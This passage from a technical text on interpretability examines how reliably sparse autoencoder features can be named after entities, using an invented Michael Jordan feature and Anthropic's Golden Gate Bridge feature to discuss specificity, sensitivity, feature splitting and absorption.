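Even the 25% is far above chance, since only 0.13% of tokens in the data are in Arabic script. A token was about 190 times as likely to be Arabic when the feature was at its weakest activity as when picked at random. These activations are therefore not just noise, even though three quarters of them are off-label.

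The same calculation shows how much specificity depends on the corpus. Suppose the feature had fired just as often per Arabic token and per other token, but the data had contained ten times as much Arabic. The ratio of Arabic to other tokens among the faintest activations would have risen from 1:3 to about 10:3, and specificity from 25% to about 77%. A collection of Jordan biographies would raise the specificity of a Jordan feature in the same way. A collection of basketball news could raise or lower it, because it would mention Jordan more often but also his teammates and rivals.

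A formula can also misclassify texts. Bricken and colleagues looked at cases where a feature for DNA sequences didn't match its formula, and in all but two, the feature was responding to DNA that the formula had missed. The formula recognised only unbroken strings of A, T, C and G, so it missed "TGG AGT" because of the space. With Hebrew, some strong activations counted as errors because they fell on spaces or punctuation, which aren't in the Hebrew alphabet. Researchers should therefore reread off-label texts in the top bin before counting them as the feature's errors.

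Counting tokens is an even simpler check. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) plots which tokens activate one feature at each activation level. Most are apostrophes, and their share rises with the level. As the paper points out, the check works only for features that fire on a small set of tokens.

Deciding whether a text is about a particular person or bridge requires a judge who can read it, because there is no distinctive alphabet to search for and searching for a name is unreliable. For a Michael Jordan feature, a search for "Jordan" would count the River Jordan and the country as correct, and would miss "he", "His Airness" and "the Bulls' number 23". A search for "Michael Jordan" would exclude the river and the country but miss even more real references, making the feature look less specific than it is. It would also accept the many other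 people called Michael Jordan.

### Claude as the judge

By 2024, language models could do that reading. Templeton and colleagues gave another Anthropic model, Claude 3 Opus, a proposed label and passages in which the activating text was highlighted. Claude rated how well the label fitted each passage on a scale from 0 to 3. The table paraphrases this scale and adds invented examples for the label "Michael Jordan", with the highlighted word in bold:

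| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The label has nothing to do with the passage, compared with ordinary internet text | "Preheat the **oven**", in a recipe |
| 1 | The label relates to the passage but not to the text near the highlight, or relates only vaguely | "The **ticket** office is shut", several sentences after a mention of Jordan |
| 2 | The label relates loosely to the highlighted text, or relates to the text near it | "**Pippen** scored twice", in a match report |
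| 3 | The label cleanly identifies the highlighted text | "Michael **Jordan** retired" |

The researchers had Claude rate roughly 1,000 activations for each of four features, using text from the SAE's training data, and checked some of the ratings by hand. They then plotted how common each score was at each activation level. They had chosen these features because their meanings seemed straightforward, so the results don't represent features in general. But in a separate comparison, randomly selected features also scored significantly better on this scale than neurons from the previous layer.

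A score of 2 is ambiguous when the label is a person's name. If the label is "Jordan", the judge could give a 2 to "Pippen" in a report that never mentions Jordan, where the label is wrong, or to "dunk" right after Jordan's name, where the passage is about him and only the highlight is slightly off. It would be better to ask the judge whether the highlighted words refer to the person and, separately, whether the passage mentions him. If both answers are no, the activation counts against the label, however closely related the subject is.

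One of the four was the Golden Gate Bridge feature, from the SAE with 34 million features. Nearly all its strongest activations were on references to the bridge, and it also responded to the bridge in images and in other languages. Some of its weaker activations were on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges, and monuments and tourist attractions elsewhere. For all four features, inputs fitted the label very well at high activation levels and less well as activation weakened.

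### Why weak activations miss the label

Templeton and colleagues offered several possible explanations but did not choose between them. The choice matters for naming because only some of the explanations mean that the label should change.

The model might use activation strength to represent confidence. After the word "Michael", the next word could be "Jordan", "Jackson" or "Phelps", so it would be reasonable for a Jordan feature to activate weakly. A judge who reads only that far would mark this as an error. If activation strength does represent confidence, it should rise as the text gives more evidence that the subject is Jordan, and the label can stay as it is.

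Alternatively, the feature might respond most strongly to central examples of its concept and weakly to related ones, as the bridge feature seems to do with other San Francisco landmarks. The label should then mention the related ones. To test whether a weak response reflects relatedness or low confidence, a researcher could use a text that leaves no doubt about its subject, such as a biography of Scottie Pippen that doesn't mention Jordan. A steady weak response to that text would point to relatedness.

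The SAE may also have learned the direction imperfectly. Bricken and colleagues suggested that a feature at a slight angle to the ideal one would behave inconsistently at low activation levels. They had some evidence for this from the SAE of a second small model, trained on the same data from a different random starting point. It contained a very similar Arabic feature, whose activity correlated with the original's at 0.91. The second feature was more specific at activation levels between 0 and 1, so at least some of the original feature's weak errors were probably accidents of training. A researcher with two SAEs can check whether the same off-label texts activate the matching feature in both.

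Another candidate is interference within the model itself, where directions that aren't exactly perpendicular register on one another.

Finally, the label may be slightly wrong in a way that shows mainly when the feature is weakly active. Templeton and colleagues labelled one feature "transit infrastructure" because it fires strongly on trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and even wormholes. It also fires weakly on mechanical instructions about which holes to put particular parts through, which the researchers considered a related concept or a generalisation of the main one. A label like "ways of getting through or across something" would also cover the holes and wormholes, and might be closer to what the feature represents.

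### Interference in numbers

The formula for a feature's activity, f(x) = ReLU(w·x + b), shows how interference produces weak activations. Let b be −2 and suppose that three texts have the following dot products with w:

| Text | w·x | w·x − 2 | Activity after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| About Jordan | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| About a teammate | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| About something else | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

The bias removes the faintest response completely, but the teammate still activates the feature at a quarter of Jordan's level.

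If w has length 1 and a text contains a concept at strength 10, the concept adds 10 × cos θ to the dot product, where θ is the angle between the concept's direction and w. A Jordan direction that lines up exactly with w adds 10, a teammate's direction at about 66 degrees adds 4, and an unrelated direction at about 81 degrees adds 1.5.

Contributions from several concepts add up. A text that contains three concepts unrelated to basketball, each contributing 1.5, has a dot product of 4.5 and an activation of 2.5, which is higher than the teammate's. An activation of about 2 could come from a related person or from a chance combination of unrelated subjects, and only reading the texts will show which. Contributions can also be negative, so other concepts in a passage may bring the score of a real reference to Jordan below 8.

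A stricter bias would make the feature more specific by stopping it from responding to the teammate. With b = −4, the teammate's activity is 0 and Jordan's is 6. But the feature could also become less sensitive. An indirect reference to Jordan, such as "the Bulls' number 23", might have a dot product of only 4 too, and the feature would then no longer respond to it.

The texts that interfere with a feature may also be about things related to the one it is named after. Templeton and colleagues compared features by the angles between their directions d. The bridge feature's close neighbours included features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, both places in San Francisco, while those for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were at larger angles. If the model generally places related things at small angles to one another, the strongest interference will often come from texts about related things. This evidence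 is indirect, though, because the angles are between the directions d, while w determines when a feature fires.

### Huben's objection

Robert Huben, a co-author of *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, challenged the bridge feature's name within weeks of its publication. In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), he argued that naming a feature after its strongest examples gives a false sense of security, and compared the name to calling water "the drowning liquid". He accepted that very high activations correspond to the bridge, but pointed out that, by Anthropic's own scoring, the text at the feature's median activation was "irrelevant" to it.

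Huben estimated that the feature's name fit less than 10% of its activations. This figure is rough because he read it by eye from the published graph. His point about the median depends less on an exact reading, because it requires only that the median activation fall in the range where most texts scored 0.

Huben also objected that Anthropic's feature pages grouped examples by evenly spaced activation levels without showing how many activations each group represented. He suggested adding each group's percentage of activations to its heading. In the invented Jordan example, the top group's heading would include "2% of activations", so readers would know not to generalise from that group.

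The objection matters more when a feature is used as an alarm than when it is used to change a model's behavior. Anthropic could force the bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum without knowing what its faint activations mean, but someone relying on an alarm needs to know. Huben's example was a system that shuts an AI down whenever its "code error" feature fires too much. Such a system would raise many false alarms, and a higher threshold would reduce them only by missing some real errors.

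The Jordan figures show how steep this trade-off can be:

| Activations that count | Share about Jordan | Share of the original 966 Jordan activations kept |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10% | 100% |
| Above 3 | 52% | 53% |
| Above 6 | 98% | 20% |

At activations above the strictest threshold, Jordan is almost always present, but that threshold excludes four fifths of the feature's activations on Jordan. These percentages also leave out every mention of Jordan on which the feature never fired.

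### Counting activations or weighing them

Templeton and colleagues had already given two reasons not to worry much about weak activations. They argued that high specificity matters most for the largest activations, because these have the most impact on the model's behaviour. They also expected very weak activations to have little meaning, and had found that rounding them down to zero can improve specificity without making the SAE's reconstruction much worse.

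The first argument implies a different way of calculating specificity. Huben's complaint counts every activation once:

count share = number of on-label activations ÷ number of all activations

A commenter on his post, who had worked with him on the earlier paper, agreed that nobody should interpret a feature by its maximum alone but thought that size should count. The commenter proposed

size-weighted share = sum of on-label activation levels ÷ sum of all activation levels

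For the Jordan feature, the 9,000 weakest activations add up to 4,500, the 800 in the middle to 3,200 and the 200 strongest to 1,400, for a total of 9,100. If on-label and off-label texts in the same bin have the same average activation level, texts about Jordan contribute about 2,880 of this total. Their size-weighted share is therefore about 32%, compared with a count share of 10%.

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues weighted the Arabic feature's activations by size, following an older study of image models. Most of the feature's total activation came from text in Arabic script, as did 81% of its activations when each was counted equally. The two methods could give quite different results for the bridge feature, because its typical activations seem not to match its label.

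The count share is the right measure for someone who knows only that the feature fired on a text and wants to know what the text is about. The size-weighted share is closer to a measure of how much of the feature's contribution to the model concerns the entity, because an activation of 8 adds eight times as much of the direction d as an activation of 1. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, the larger activation also has eight times the effect on the output, apart from a rescaling step. For larger models they had only heuristic arguments for this, which they acknowledged were not conclusive.

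### Do weak activations matter to the model?

Rounding weak activations to zero and measuring the rise in reconstruction error is not a very sensitive test of whether they matter, because the rise can be small even if many of them do something. Training penalises the squared error, and removing an activation of size f adds roughly f² to it (if d has length 1 and the existing error doesn't point along d). Removing an activation of 7 therefore adds about 49, while removing one of 0.5 adds about 0.25. In the Jordan example, the bottom bin contains 90% of the feature's activations and about half of its total activation, but removing that bin would add only about 9% as much squared error as removing the feature entirely.

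As a variation, Huben suggested in the comments that a display of active features could hide any activation below about half of the feature's maximum. This would make the display easier to read, and a name like "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" would mostly be right when it appeared. But later layers of the model could still respond to the hidden activations.

In reply to the argument from size, the commenter said that small activations still matter, even though removing them harms the model's predictions less than removing large ones. Suppose that a feature in a later layer combines the bridge feature with a feature for positive sentiment. A researcher who understands only strong bridge activations could explain the later feature when the text is about the bridge, but not when the bridge feature is faintly active on something else. The commenter also suggested that a concept such as deception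 could be spread across the weak activations of many features with unrelated names, where someone who ignored everything below a threshold would never find it.

The commenter mentioned one piece of evidence against this view. When Anthropic suppressed the code error feature on a program with a bug, the model predicted the output of a correct program, which suggests that the concept wasn't hidden elsewhere. But the bug would have activated that feature strongly, and Anthropic forced it to a large negative value instead of just removing its weak activity. The experiment supports the feature's name when its activity is high, but provides little evidence about whether the name fits when activity is low.

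The disagreement is partly about which criterion a feature must meet to be named after something. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* separates several criteria researchers use for saying that a unit has a single meaning, including whether it reliably detects a concept and whether it plays a single causal role. Huben was judging the bridge feature as a detector, whereas Anthropic's reply about large activations concerned its influence on the model. The reply doesn't answer his objection, which holds if any activation, however small, counts as a detection.

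### Later evidence on weak activations

More recent experiments suggest that weak activations often do have some recognisable meaning. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, tested this without labels. They showed a judge five passages of 32 tokens each. Four activated the same feature and came from the same tenth of its activation distribution. The fifth activated other features but not that one. The judge had to pick out the fifth passage, and random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

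The two researchers were the human judges and averaged 64% accuracy across 105 features from a small language model, SmolLM2 135M. With passages from the strongest tenths of activations, they averaged 78%. In a larger test of 1,800 features, with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, accuracy was lower for weak activations but still well above chance. For the most interpretable group of features, it stayed above 75% even in the weakest tenths, which makes it hard to dismiss all weak activations as noise.

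However, an odd-one-out test doesn't confirm an entity label. If a feature labelled "Jordan" fires weakly on passages about Pippen, Larry Bird, a basketball coach and a basketball arena, a judge will easily pick out a recipe as the odd one out. The feature would get a perfect score although none of the four passages is about Jordan. The test shows that the weak examples have something in common, but someone still has to compare them with the label.

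A second experiment, closer to the naming problem, used five passages that all activated the same feature, with one from a different tenth of the distribution of activation strengths. When four were from the strongest tenth and one from the weakest, Llama found the odd one out 51% of the time. When most of the passages were weak, it did no better than chance, and it found a strong passage among weak ones only about 13% of the time. Paulo and Belrose concluded that most features are not both purely on-or-off and limited to one meaning, because strong and weak examples of such a feature would look alike.

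An over-narrow entity label would produce this lopsided pattern, because a passage about Pippen stands out among four about Jordan, while a passage about Jordan doesn't stand out among four on various basketball subjects. Other kinds of feature could also produce it, and the study doesn't report results for people's names separately. Anyone naming a particular feature could run the same comparison on it with little effort before reading hundreds of texts.

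Neither experiment changed the model's activations, so neither shows how much weak activations affect its output. Paulo and Belrose mention that they tried in 2025 to replace a model's real feature activations with values predicted from the features' labels, with mostly negative results. The labels evidently left out something the model needed, which could have been the weak activations, the exact size of the strong ones, or both.

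## Testing sensitivity: does the feature fire whenever the entity appears?

Reading the texts that activate a feature, even a careful sample from every activation level, never shows which texts should have activated it but didn't. In the invented table of 100,000 passages, the Jordan feature did not fire on 99,900, and 210 of those were about Jordan. Someone reading those 99,900 at random would find about one passage on Jordan in every 476, and would have only a 19% chance of finding any in the first 100. The researcher therefore has to collect texts about Jordan without using the feature to select them, because it would fire on every passage chosen that way.

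In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues made only a basic check of sensitivity. They took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and found that the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature on every version. This is about the easiest test possible, because the sentence defines the bridge.

### Searching for the name

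A person's name can serve as a search term, which a subject like brain science doesn't have. To test a "Michael Jordan" feature, a researcher searches a corpus for the name, removes passages about other people who share it, runs the rest through the model and counts how many activate the feature. Only activations from "Jordan" onward should count, because the model processes text from left to right and doesn't yet have the surname at "Michael".

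The search finds only passages that contain the full name, and these are probably the easiest for the feature to detect. The invented figures below divide up the 300 passages about Jordan:

| How the passage refers to Jordan | Passages | Feature active |
|---|---|---|
| By his full name | 120 | 84 (70%) |
| Only in other ways, such as "he" or "MJ" | 180 | 6 (3%) |
| All | 300 | 90 (30%) |

A researcher who searched only for the full name would report a sensitivity of 70%, when the true figure is 30%. Searching for "MJ" and "His Airness" as well would help, but it would still miss any nicknames the researcher didn't think of, and searching for "he" would return too many passages about other people. The 70% figure is still useful if the researcher reports it as sensitivity to the full name.

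A search can also show whether to expect a feature for someone. Templeton and colleagues searched for the names of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods to estimate how often each appeared in the training data. The search had some false positives, such as the ordinary word "lead" for the element. Their largest SAE had about 12 million features that ever fired, and a concept that appeared slightly less than once in 12 million tokens had an even chance of having its own feature. If the same holds for people, there is little point in looking for a dedicated feature for someone whose name appears once in a billion tokens.

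### Having a model rate passages

A language model can recognise a passage about Jordan that never names him. In July 2024, Anthropic used this ability to test the four features that *Scaling Monosemanticity* had examined most closely, and called the method dataset filtering. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens for each of the four concepts. It wrote out its reasoning before rating each snippet's relevance to the concept from 0 to 10, based on how often the snippet mentioned the concept and how central it was. The researchers kept the snippets rated 9 or 10 and counted how many activated the feature on at least one token. Different versions of Claude gave similar ratings, and human spot checks agreed with them.

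The features mostly failed to fire on these snippets. The table gives one miss for each of the three concepts that had enough data, along with the feature that fired on the most top-rated snippets:

| Concept | A top-rated snippet that the original feature missed | What the most responsive feature fires on |
|---|---|---|
| Brain sciences | A technical passage on nerve fibres and scar tissue | Experimental methods in studies of human subjects |
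| Transit infrastructure | A forum discussion of ring-road traffic and tunnel boring | Unknown (the team found it hard to interpret) |
| Popular tourist attractions | A description of the temple of Angkor Wat from the air | The history of tourist attractions |

The original features responded to more top-rated snippets than most features in their SAEs, ranking between the top 0.1% and the top 10%. But in an SAE with a million features, up to about 1,000 others could respond to more snippets than a feature in the top 0.1%.

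The feature for the history of tourist attractions fired on every snippet rated 9 or 10, but it missed some when the researchers included snippets with lower ratings. A feature that fired on all text would also have perfect sensitivity, so the figure means little without the feature's specificity. The researchers also found this feature by comparing every feature in the SAE on the same snippets. The best scorer among so many features usually benefits from some luck, so this one would probably do slightly worse on new snippets.

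The main difficulty in testing a feature for a single entity is finding enough text. The 160,000 snippets contain about 20 million tokens, but too few passages about the Golden Gate Bridge to test the bridge feature. If a person is the subject of one snippet in 20,000, the sample would contain about eight snippets about that person. If the feature fired on four of the eight, its true sensitivity could be from about 16% to 84%. A researcher could first search for words like "Bulls", "NBA" and "Nike" and have the model rate only the matches, but this would miss any passage about Jordan that uses none of those words.

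The ratings also exclude some real references. A snippet that mentions Jordan once in a list of famous athletes would get a low relevance score, so a name search would test whether the feature fires on passing mentions, but dataset filtering would not. Anthropic also ran each snippet through the model within 2,048 tokens of surrounding text. If the name came just before the snippet, the model could use it to identify "he", but the rater, given only 128 tokens, could not.

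### Writing new texts from the old ones

Searching and filtering both start from a label, so a miss could mean the feature is unreliable or the label is wrong. Tian and colleagues tried to separate these two explanations by testing features without using labels. They collected 15 activating examples for each feature from 2 million tokens of text. Ten were the strongest, and the other five were drawn at random, with stronger activations more likely to be chosen. They cut each example to the activating token and ten tokens on either side. GPT-4.1 mini then read all 15, with the activating words marked, and wrote ten new texts that kept what the examples had in common and differed only in the ways the examples did. The feature's sensitivity was the share of these new texts that activated it.

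In early trials, the researchers also gave GPT-4.1 mini an automatically written description of the feature, but this made the texts it wrote less likely to activate the feature. After reading some examples, they thought the descriptions were sometimes too general and imprecise.

The main test used an SAE with about a million features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B. Of the 10,000 features the researchers sampled, 2,061 passed their filters, and most of these had high sensitivity. The 82 unreliable features mentioned earlier were only about 6% of those with high interpretability scores, but they show that a high score doesn't guarantee high sensitivity. The correlation between the two was only 0.24.

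Some misses might have occurred because GPT-4.1 mini wrote poor imitations of the activating examples. To check this, the researchers asked people to compare texts with a feature's activating examples, without telling them where each text came from. The people judged 79% of the 62 missed texts indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of 24 texts that had activated the feature. They called only one missed text unrelated. This is good evidence that the features, not the writing, caused most of the misses. However, eight of the highly interpretable features never fired on their new texts, and for three of them the reason may be that the texts began with the words meant to activate the feature, which left no earlier context.

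The filters probably excluded many features for people. A feature had to have 15 examples in 2 million tokens, or about one in every 133,000, and to fire on at least 90% of its shortened examples. A Jordan feature that fires on "he" several sentences after the name would often fail the second requirement, because shortening the examples removes the name. In a separate set of 112 smaller SAEs, this second filter removed about 36% of features and raised average sensitivity from 0.83 to 0.98. Some of the excluded features may have been unreliable, while others may just have needed more context.

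Larger SAEs had less sensitive features. Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 in SAEs with about a million. The difference remained when the researchers adjusted for how often features fired, and they found the same trend in all seven types of SAE in the set of 112. This is a problem for entity labels because features for rarer people should appear in larger SAEs.

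### Rewording texts that activate the feature

A simpler test that needs no labels is to take a text that activates a feature, reword it without changing its meaning, and check whether the feature still fires. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to SAEs that keep only the k highest-scoring features for each input and set the rest to zero. In these SAEs, a feature can stop firing because other features overtake it, even if its own score hardly changes.

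The main experiments used GPT-2. Rare features stayed active on 65% of reworded texts in the smallest SAE (3,072 features, k = 32) and 58.5% in the largest (12,288 features, k = 128). On a larger held-out set of texts, the figure for the largest SAE was only 46.7%. For common features, the rate on the first set fell only slightly, from 99.8% to 95.6%.

To find the cause, the researchers varied the number of features and k separately. Averaged over the other setting, the sensitivity of rare features was:

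| Value of k | Sensitivity | Number of features in the SAE | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64.5% | 3,072 | 57.5% |
| 64 | 59.1% | 6,144 | 58.9% |
| 128 | 49.7% | 12,288 | 57.0% |

Huang and colleagues found that sensitivity fell when more features were active at once (a higher k), and that the total number of features made little difference. By contrast, Tian and colleagues had found that sensitivity fell as SAEs got larger and rose when more features were active at once. Differences in what they measured may explain much of the conflict. Tian and colleagues started mostly from a feature's strongest examples, while Huang and colleagues counted any text on which the feature was active at all. Raising k lets in more features that barely qualify, and rewording the text often makes these inactive. In the GPT-2 SAE, features closest to the cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time after rewording,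 compared with 0.6% for those furthest above it. One feature fell from 128th place, just inside the cutoff, to 155th. Size may also matter more in some models than in GPT-2. On Gemma 2 9B, with k kept at 64, the sensitivity of rare features fell slightly, from 67.2% to 64.7%, when Huang and colleagues increased the number of features from 16,384 to 65,536.

Neither study settles how reliable features for people are. In the GPT-2 experiments, "rare" features were active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, and the averages left out anything rarer. The Kevin Durant feature on Neuronpedia is active on about 0.011% of tokens. Huang and colleagues also averaged the activation vectors of all the tokens in a text before checking for the feature, which could easily hide a feature that fires on a single name.

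### Feature splitting

A feature can miss an entity because of feature splitting, in which a larger SAE divides the entity among several features. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their smallest SAE, two in the middle one and eleven more specific ones in the largest.

A feature for Michael Jordan could split in the same way. Suppose a small SAE has one feature that fires on all 300 passages about him. A larger SAE might have one feature for his Bulls career, which fires on 150 of the passages, one for his shoes, which fires on 90, and one for his ownership of a basketball team, which fires on 60. All three could have perfect specificity, but their sensitivities for "Michael Jordan" would be 50%, 30% and 20%. Someone who found only the first would probably call it the Michael Jordan feature, since every passage it fires on is about him.

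Splitting does little harm if someone notices it. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE with separate features for words that begin with a lowercase "l" and an uppercase "L", and noted that one feature or two may be more useful depending on the purpose. To detect splits, they trained a simple classifier to recognise the concept from the single most useful feature, then added features one at a time. If an extra feature raised the classifier's combined score for precision and recall by more than 0.03, they counted it as part of a split. For the letter L, the second feature raised the score by about 0.08 and later ones by less than 0.01. The same procedure would work for Jordan, with passages already marked as being about him or not.

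### Feature absorption

Chanin and colleagues describe a feature in a Gemma 2 2B SAE that seemed to detect words starting with S. It fired on most of these words but not on "short", where a separate feature for that word fired instead. They call this feature absorption, because the narrower feature fires in place of the general one on some words.

The researchers showed this by experiment. The "short" feature's direction pointed only slightly towards "starts with S", about a fifth as much as the general feature's did. But the "short" feature was about five times as active on this word as the general feature was on others, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstructed vector. Setting the "short" feature to zero reduced the model's preference for answering "S" far more than setting any other feature to zero. When the researchers first removed the "starts with S"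 part from the feature's direction, setting the feature to zero no longer had a significant effect.

Training encourages absorption because it rewards low total activity. Suppose that p and j are perpendicular directions of length 1, where p represents "basketball player" and j represents whatever is particular to Jordan. An ordinary player's activation vector is p, and Jordan's is p + j. An SAE could learn one feature for players, with w = d = p, and one for Jordan, with w = d = j. Both would be active whenever the text is about Jordan.

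Alternatively, the players feature could have w = p − j and d = p, while the Jordan feature has w = j and d = p + j. On Jordan, the players feature now has activity (p − j)·(p + j) = 1 − 1 = 0, and the Jordan feature alone supplies the whole vector p + j:

| Text about | Separate features (players, Jordan) | After absorption (players, Jordan) |
|---|---|---|
| Another player | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Jordan | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |

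Both versions reconstruct every vector perfectly, but absorption halves the total activity on Jordan. Chanin and colleagues prove that training of this kind favours absorption whenever one concept always comes with another. Templeton and colleagues penalised activity multiplied by the length of d. This raises the penalty on the absorbing feature, because p + j has length √2, but the weighted total on Jordan would still fall from 2 to about 1.41.

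After absorption, the players feature doesn't fire on Jordan, the most famous player, even though "basketball players" still looks like a good label for it. A Jordan feature can develop the same kind of gap. If the SAE also has a feature for the word "MJ", that feature might absorb Jordan's direction, as the "short" feature did with the direction for the letter S, and the Jordan feature would then not fire on "MJ".

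The general feature doesn't always stop firing completely. In a small simulation with synthetic data, Chanin and colleagues varied the strength of the general concept. The general feature had an activity of 1.00 when its concept appeared alone, but only 0.22 when the narrower concept was also present. When the general concept was at three quarters of its usual strength, the feature didn't fire at all. So if a "basketball players" feature fires weakly on Jordan, it would be a mistake to conclude that he is a less typical player, because he may be a central example that another feature mostly covers.

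Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that other groups had published, and found more of it in SAEs that were larger or allowed fewer features to be active. They think their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts a case only if one other feature dominates the model's answer and that feature's direction points at least slightly towards the missing concept. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives a looser measure. In its worked example, the general feature fires on seven of ten words that start with S and other features cover the remaining three, so the general feature's sensitivity is 70% and the absorption score is 30%. This measure could mislead when applied to people, because some other feature will nearly always be active on a passage about Jordan, whether or not it has absorbed anything.

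Spelling suits this research because anyone can check a word's first letter. Identifying every passage in which a model recognises Jordan is much harder, and these experiments don't show how often absorption affects features for people.

### Families of features

When Anthropic looked at passages that the brain-sciences feature had missed, it often found other features that seemed to cover some of them. One tended to fire very close to the word "brain", where the brain-sciences feature often didn't. Anthropic had seen a similar group in its early one-layer model, where several features for Arabic script covered different cases of the definite article. Together, the features in such a group can detect an entity that no single one detects reliably.

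To measure the sensitivity of a family, a researcher can count a passage as detected if any member fires. Suppose three features fire on 90, 80 and 60 of the 300 Jordan passages, and together they cover 210 different passages. The family's sensitivity is 70%, compared with 30% for the best single feature. But if the three also fire on 10, 30 and 60 passages that aren't about Jordan, with no overlap, the family's specificity is 210 out of 310, or 68%, while the first feature alone has 90%. Adding enough features will cover every passage about Jordan, but also a lot of other text.

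The features that together represent an entity don't have to be about that entity. For example, Templeton and colleagues wrote that "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would be enough to specify New York City. In Anthropic's July 2024 update, Chris Olah wrote that Claude knew who he was, although the team was a long way from finding a feature for him. Anthropic also couldn't explain every clear instance of its concepts with interpretable features, and thought that its SAEs might be missing some of the model's knowledge.

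### A bad label or a bad feature

When a feature misses a passage about the entity, the problem may be the label or the feature itself. If the feature fires reliably on Jordan in match reports but never on Jordan in advertisements, the feature is good but its label is too broad. Changing the label won't help if the feature fires on six match reports out of ten and no reader can tell those six from the other four.

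The brain-sciences feature's label may be too broad. In the feature's strongest examples, people recommend books on neuroscience or ask whether they should study it. The passage on nerve fibres that it missed comes from a technical research text. A narrower label, such as "people discussing books and courses about the brain", would not have predicted activity on that passage. Nobody seems to have tested this label, so it is only a guess.

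Anthropic's features mostly did not fire on passages chosen to fit a label, whereas most of the features Tian and colleagues tested fired on most of the texts chosen to resemble their activating examples. This difference also suggests that labels are too broad. We would expect it if features usually respond to text similar to their activating examples, and labels cover much more than those examples. But the comparison is weak, because the two groups studied different models and Anthropic reported on only three features.

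A high score on the test of Tian and colleagues doesn't justify naming a feature after someone. If all the examples are match reports about Jordan, the new texts will be match reports too, and the feature can score 100% without firing on an advertisement that mentions him. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids labels in another way, by training SAEs on artificial vectors built from 16,384 known features. Researchers can then calculate each learned feature's precision and recall against the true feature it matches best. This can show which kinds of SAE produce unreliable features, but not whether a name fits a particular feature in a real model.

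The misses are the best evidence of why a single feature has low sensitivity. A researcher can collect passages about Jordan by searching and filtering, then compare those that activate the feature with those that don't. If the misses are all advertisements, the researcher should narrow the label to exclude them and test the new label on fresh passages. A large rise in sensitivity would mean that the old label was too broad. If the researcher sees no difference between the two groups, the next step is to check which other features fire on the missed mentions of Jordan. A narrower feature that always fires on them, and whose direction d points partly the same way as the Jordan feature's, would suggest absorption.

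## Testing related people, shared names and shared attributes

Several labels can still fit a feature after a researcher has carefully sampled ordinary text, because the things the labels name often occur together. Most passages about Michael Jordan contain his surname, mention basketball and concern someone very famous, so a feature that responds to any one of these will fire on most of those passages. To find out which of these the feature responds to, the researcher writes a contrast set, made up of texts that contain some of them without the others, and compares how active the feature is on each text.

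### A contrast set for Michael Jordan

Some of the texts should be about Michael Jordan without naming him, using a nickname such as "His Airness" or a description such as "the guard who won six titles with Chicago". Others should use one or both of his names for someone or something else, such as the swimmer Michael Phelps, the country of Jordan, or the actor Michael B. Jordan. The set should also include texts about his teammate Scottie Pippen, a player from another team such as Larry Bird, the Air Jordan shoe brand, and someone about as famous in another field, such as Madonna. A text about an invented basketball player is useful too, because no model can have learned the name.

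The table shows how five idealised features would respond. Each column is a different feature, headed by its correct label, and all five fire strongly on "Michael Jordan":

| Text about | Jordan himself | The word "Jordan" | Bulls players | Basketball players | Any familiar name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan, by his full name | strong | strong | strong | strong | strong |
| Jordan, as "His Airness" | strong | none | strong | strong | strong |
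| Michael Phelps | none | none | none | none | strong |
| Jordan, the country | none | strong | none | none | strong |
| Michael B. Jordan | none | strong | none | none | strong |
| Scottie Pippen | none | none | strong | strong | strong |
| Larry Bird | none | none | none | strong | strong |
| Air Jordan shoes | weak | strong | none | weak | strong |
| Madonna | none | none | none | none | strong |
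| An invented player | none | none | none | strong | none |

Real features will often give mixed results. One that fires on both Michael Jordan and Michael B. Jordan, but not on Phelps, the country or "His Airness", probably detects "Michael" and "Jordan" together, like the unit with weights M + J in the teaching example. The looser version of that unit also fired weakly on Phelps, but it would not fire on Pippen. A weak response to Phelps therefore suggests that the feature responds to names, and a weak response to Pippen suggests subject matter, unless the response comes from interference.

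The shoes are the hardest case to interpret because Nike named them after Jordan, so a response could come from the word "Jordan" or from an association with the man. The researcher can test this with a description that leaves out the word, such as "the Nike shoes with the leaping-player logo".

Another good test is to keep the person and change the attribute. Jordan played minor-league baseball in 1994, so a text about that season can feature him without basketball. A text about Pippen tests the reverse case, basketball without Jordan. If the feature fires as strongly on the baseball text as on a text about Jordan's championships, basketball isn't what activates it.

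The texts should otherwise be as alike as possible. For example, "Last night I watched a long interview with ..." works for every person in the set. The researcher should read the feature's activity at the last token of the name, since nothing after that point can affect it. They should also use several sentences per person in case one is unusual.

### Cells named after celebrities

Neuroscientists have long disagreed about whether a single neuron can represent a single person. Cao (2025) describes two extreme models. In one, each neuron responds to many faces that share attributes such as shape or skin tone, and recognising someone takes many neurons. In the other, highly selective neurons respond to one person regardless of how that person looks.

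The best-known evidence comes from Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*. They recorded from the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, in eight people with epilepsy whose doctors had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. In earlier patients, the researchers had noticed one unit that responded only to pictures of Bill Clinton and another only to pictures of Michael Jordan. A "unit" is either one neuron or a few that the electrode can't separate.

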